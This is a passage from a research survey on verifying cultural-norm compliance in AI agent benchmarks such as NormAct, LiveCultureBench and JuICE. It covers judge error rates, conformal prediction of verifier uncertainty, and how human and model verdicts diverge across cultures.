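Deciding whether an agent's action follows a norm means linking the action to the norm, so scoring a test raises the same problem as specifying the agent's behaviour. NormAct's scoring rules are mostly hand-written and have the defects typical of such rules. In the task about respecting a friend's belongings, picking up any object counts as a violation, even if the friend has just agreed to it. In the task with a toy and a person nearby, an agent gets full marks for speaking to that person, even if it never gets the toy.

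GPT-4o-mini scored the parts of four NormAct tasks that depend on what the agent said. A person checked the scores for 240 outputs and agreed with 238. This suggests that the scorer applied its rules correctly, but the person used the same rules, so the check would not have revealed a bad rule.

*WorldBench* (2026), which has 1,600 tasks in seven languages and eight cultures, uses functions to check the final state of the agent's environment. This works well for a booking or a document, but it would miss an agent that cut in line unless the final state recorded the order in which people were served.

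In LiveCultureBench, the verifier receives the agent's action, the conversation and the list of norms, and outputs a 1 or a 0 for each norm. Pham and colleagues compared its decisions about violations with human labels for 200 cases. About 12 of every 100 violations it reported were not violations according to the labels, and it missed about 9 of every 100 violations that the humans had labelled. This accuracy is good enough to tell Gemini 2.5 Pro from Llama 3 8B, but not to rank Qwen3-32B above Llama 3.3 70B on a difference of 0.02.

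People labelled 400 cases for this task, half for calibration and half for testing. Nine models, each running for 1,000 days of up to 30 steps, could produce 270,000 steps, so people checked the equivalent of about one step in 700.

The LiveCultureBench verifier was given a list of what to look for. *JuICE* (2026) instead asked models to find cultural and linguistic errors in stories and advice without such a list. Native speakers from four countries had marked the errors. In one story set in Bangladesh, for instance, the characters meet at a coffee shop, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.89 for the LiveCultureBench verifier. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are found. JuICE is harder partly because models must locate the exact passage, but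 a verifier that only checks a list cannot report an offence missing from it.

The choice of verifier also matters. Liu and colleagues tried two models, each as both conversation partner and verifier. People accepted 55 of 60 verdicts from Gemma4-31B and 44 of 60 from Qwen3-32B.

### Estimating the verifier's doubt

A single verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Pham and colleagues therefore used conformal prediction, a method that replaces one answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set misses the right one. For a yes-or-no question, the obvious set is {violated, not violated}, which is always right and useless. They used a version for language models in which the set contains whole replies, each with reasons and a verdict:

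1. Choose an acceptable risk, such as 5%.
2. Have the verifier judge the same case repeatedly.
3. Discard replies to which the model assigns a low probability, and replies that nearly repeat an earlier one.
4. Stop when the best remaining reply is good enough.

The 200 calibration cases determine what counts as "low", "nearly" and "good enough". With these settings, at least one reply in the set must agree with the human label in at least 95% of cases. Pham and colleagues tested six risk levels from 5% to 35%, and the average error never exceeded the chosen level. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

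The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a set that contains both verdicts always includes the right one. If each reply is independently right 80% of the time, two replies include a right one with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, which meets the 95% target. But they disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so nearly a third of the sets would contain both verdicts and would not show which is right.

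Disagreement still helps researchers decide which cases people should check. In this example, when the two replies agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 out of 0.68). A researcher could accept those verdicts and have a person check the other third. Real replies are less independent than the example assumes. If the verifier gets a Filipino norm wrong, it may make the same mistake every time, so its replies will agree even though they are wrong.

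The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and holds only on average. A verifier could miss the human verdict in 2% of English cases and 20% of Filipino ones and still meet a 5% target overall if English cases were common enough.

### Whose verdict is the right one?

Verifiers' agreement with human judgements can vary widely between cultures. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five models' ratings of AI-generated stories with ratings by representatives of five African communities. For the Luo, every model's ratings followed the community's closely, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.89. For the AmaXhosa, no model's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The representatives rated the Xichangana stories 24.5 on average, while the models gave them scores in the 60s. A conformal procedure calibrated on all five communities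 together could hide these differences.

People from different cultures may also disagree about the same behaviour. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 annotators in 12 countries whether an AI system in a short scene was behaving badly, for example by stereotyping someone or encouraging a delusion. The majority in every country gave the same answer on only one of 11 questions, and on four questions some countries gave opposite answers. Each country had only five annotators, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The models agreed moderately with the national majorities, and agreed most in countries where the annotators agreed with each other.

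Adding more verifiers may not help. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement between models was particularly weak for cultural sensitivity, so the result of a majority vote would depend on which models were included.

*Jury Duty* (2026) proposes comparing a verifier with several culturally distinct groups of people and reporting its agreement with each. If LiveCultureBench did this, its score of 0.89 might be 0.95 for one culture and 0.70 for another, and a developer could see which cultures still need human judges.
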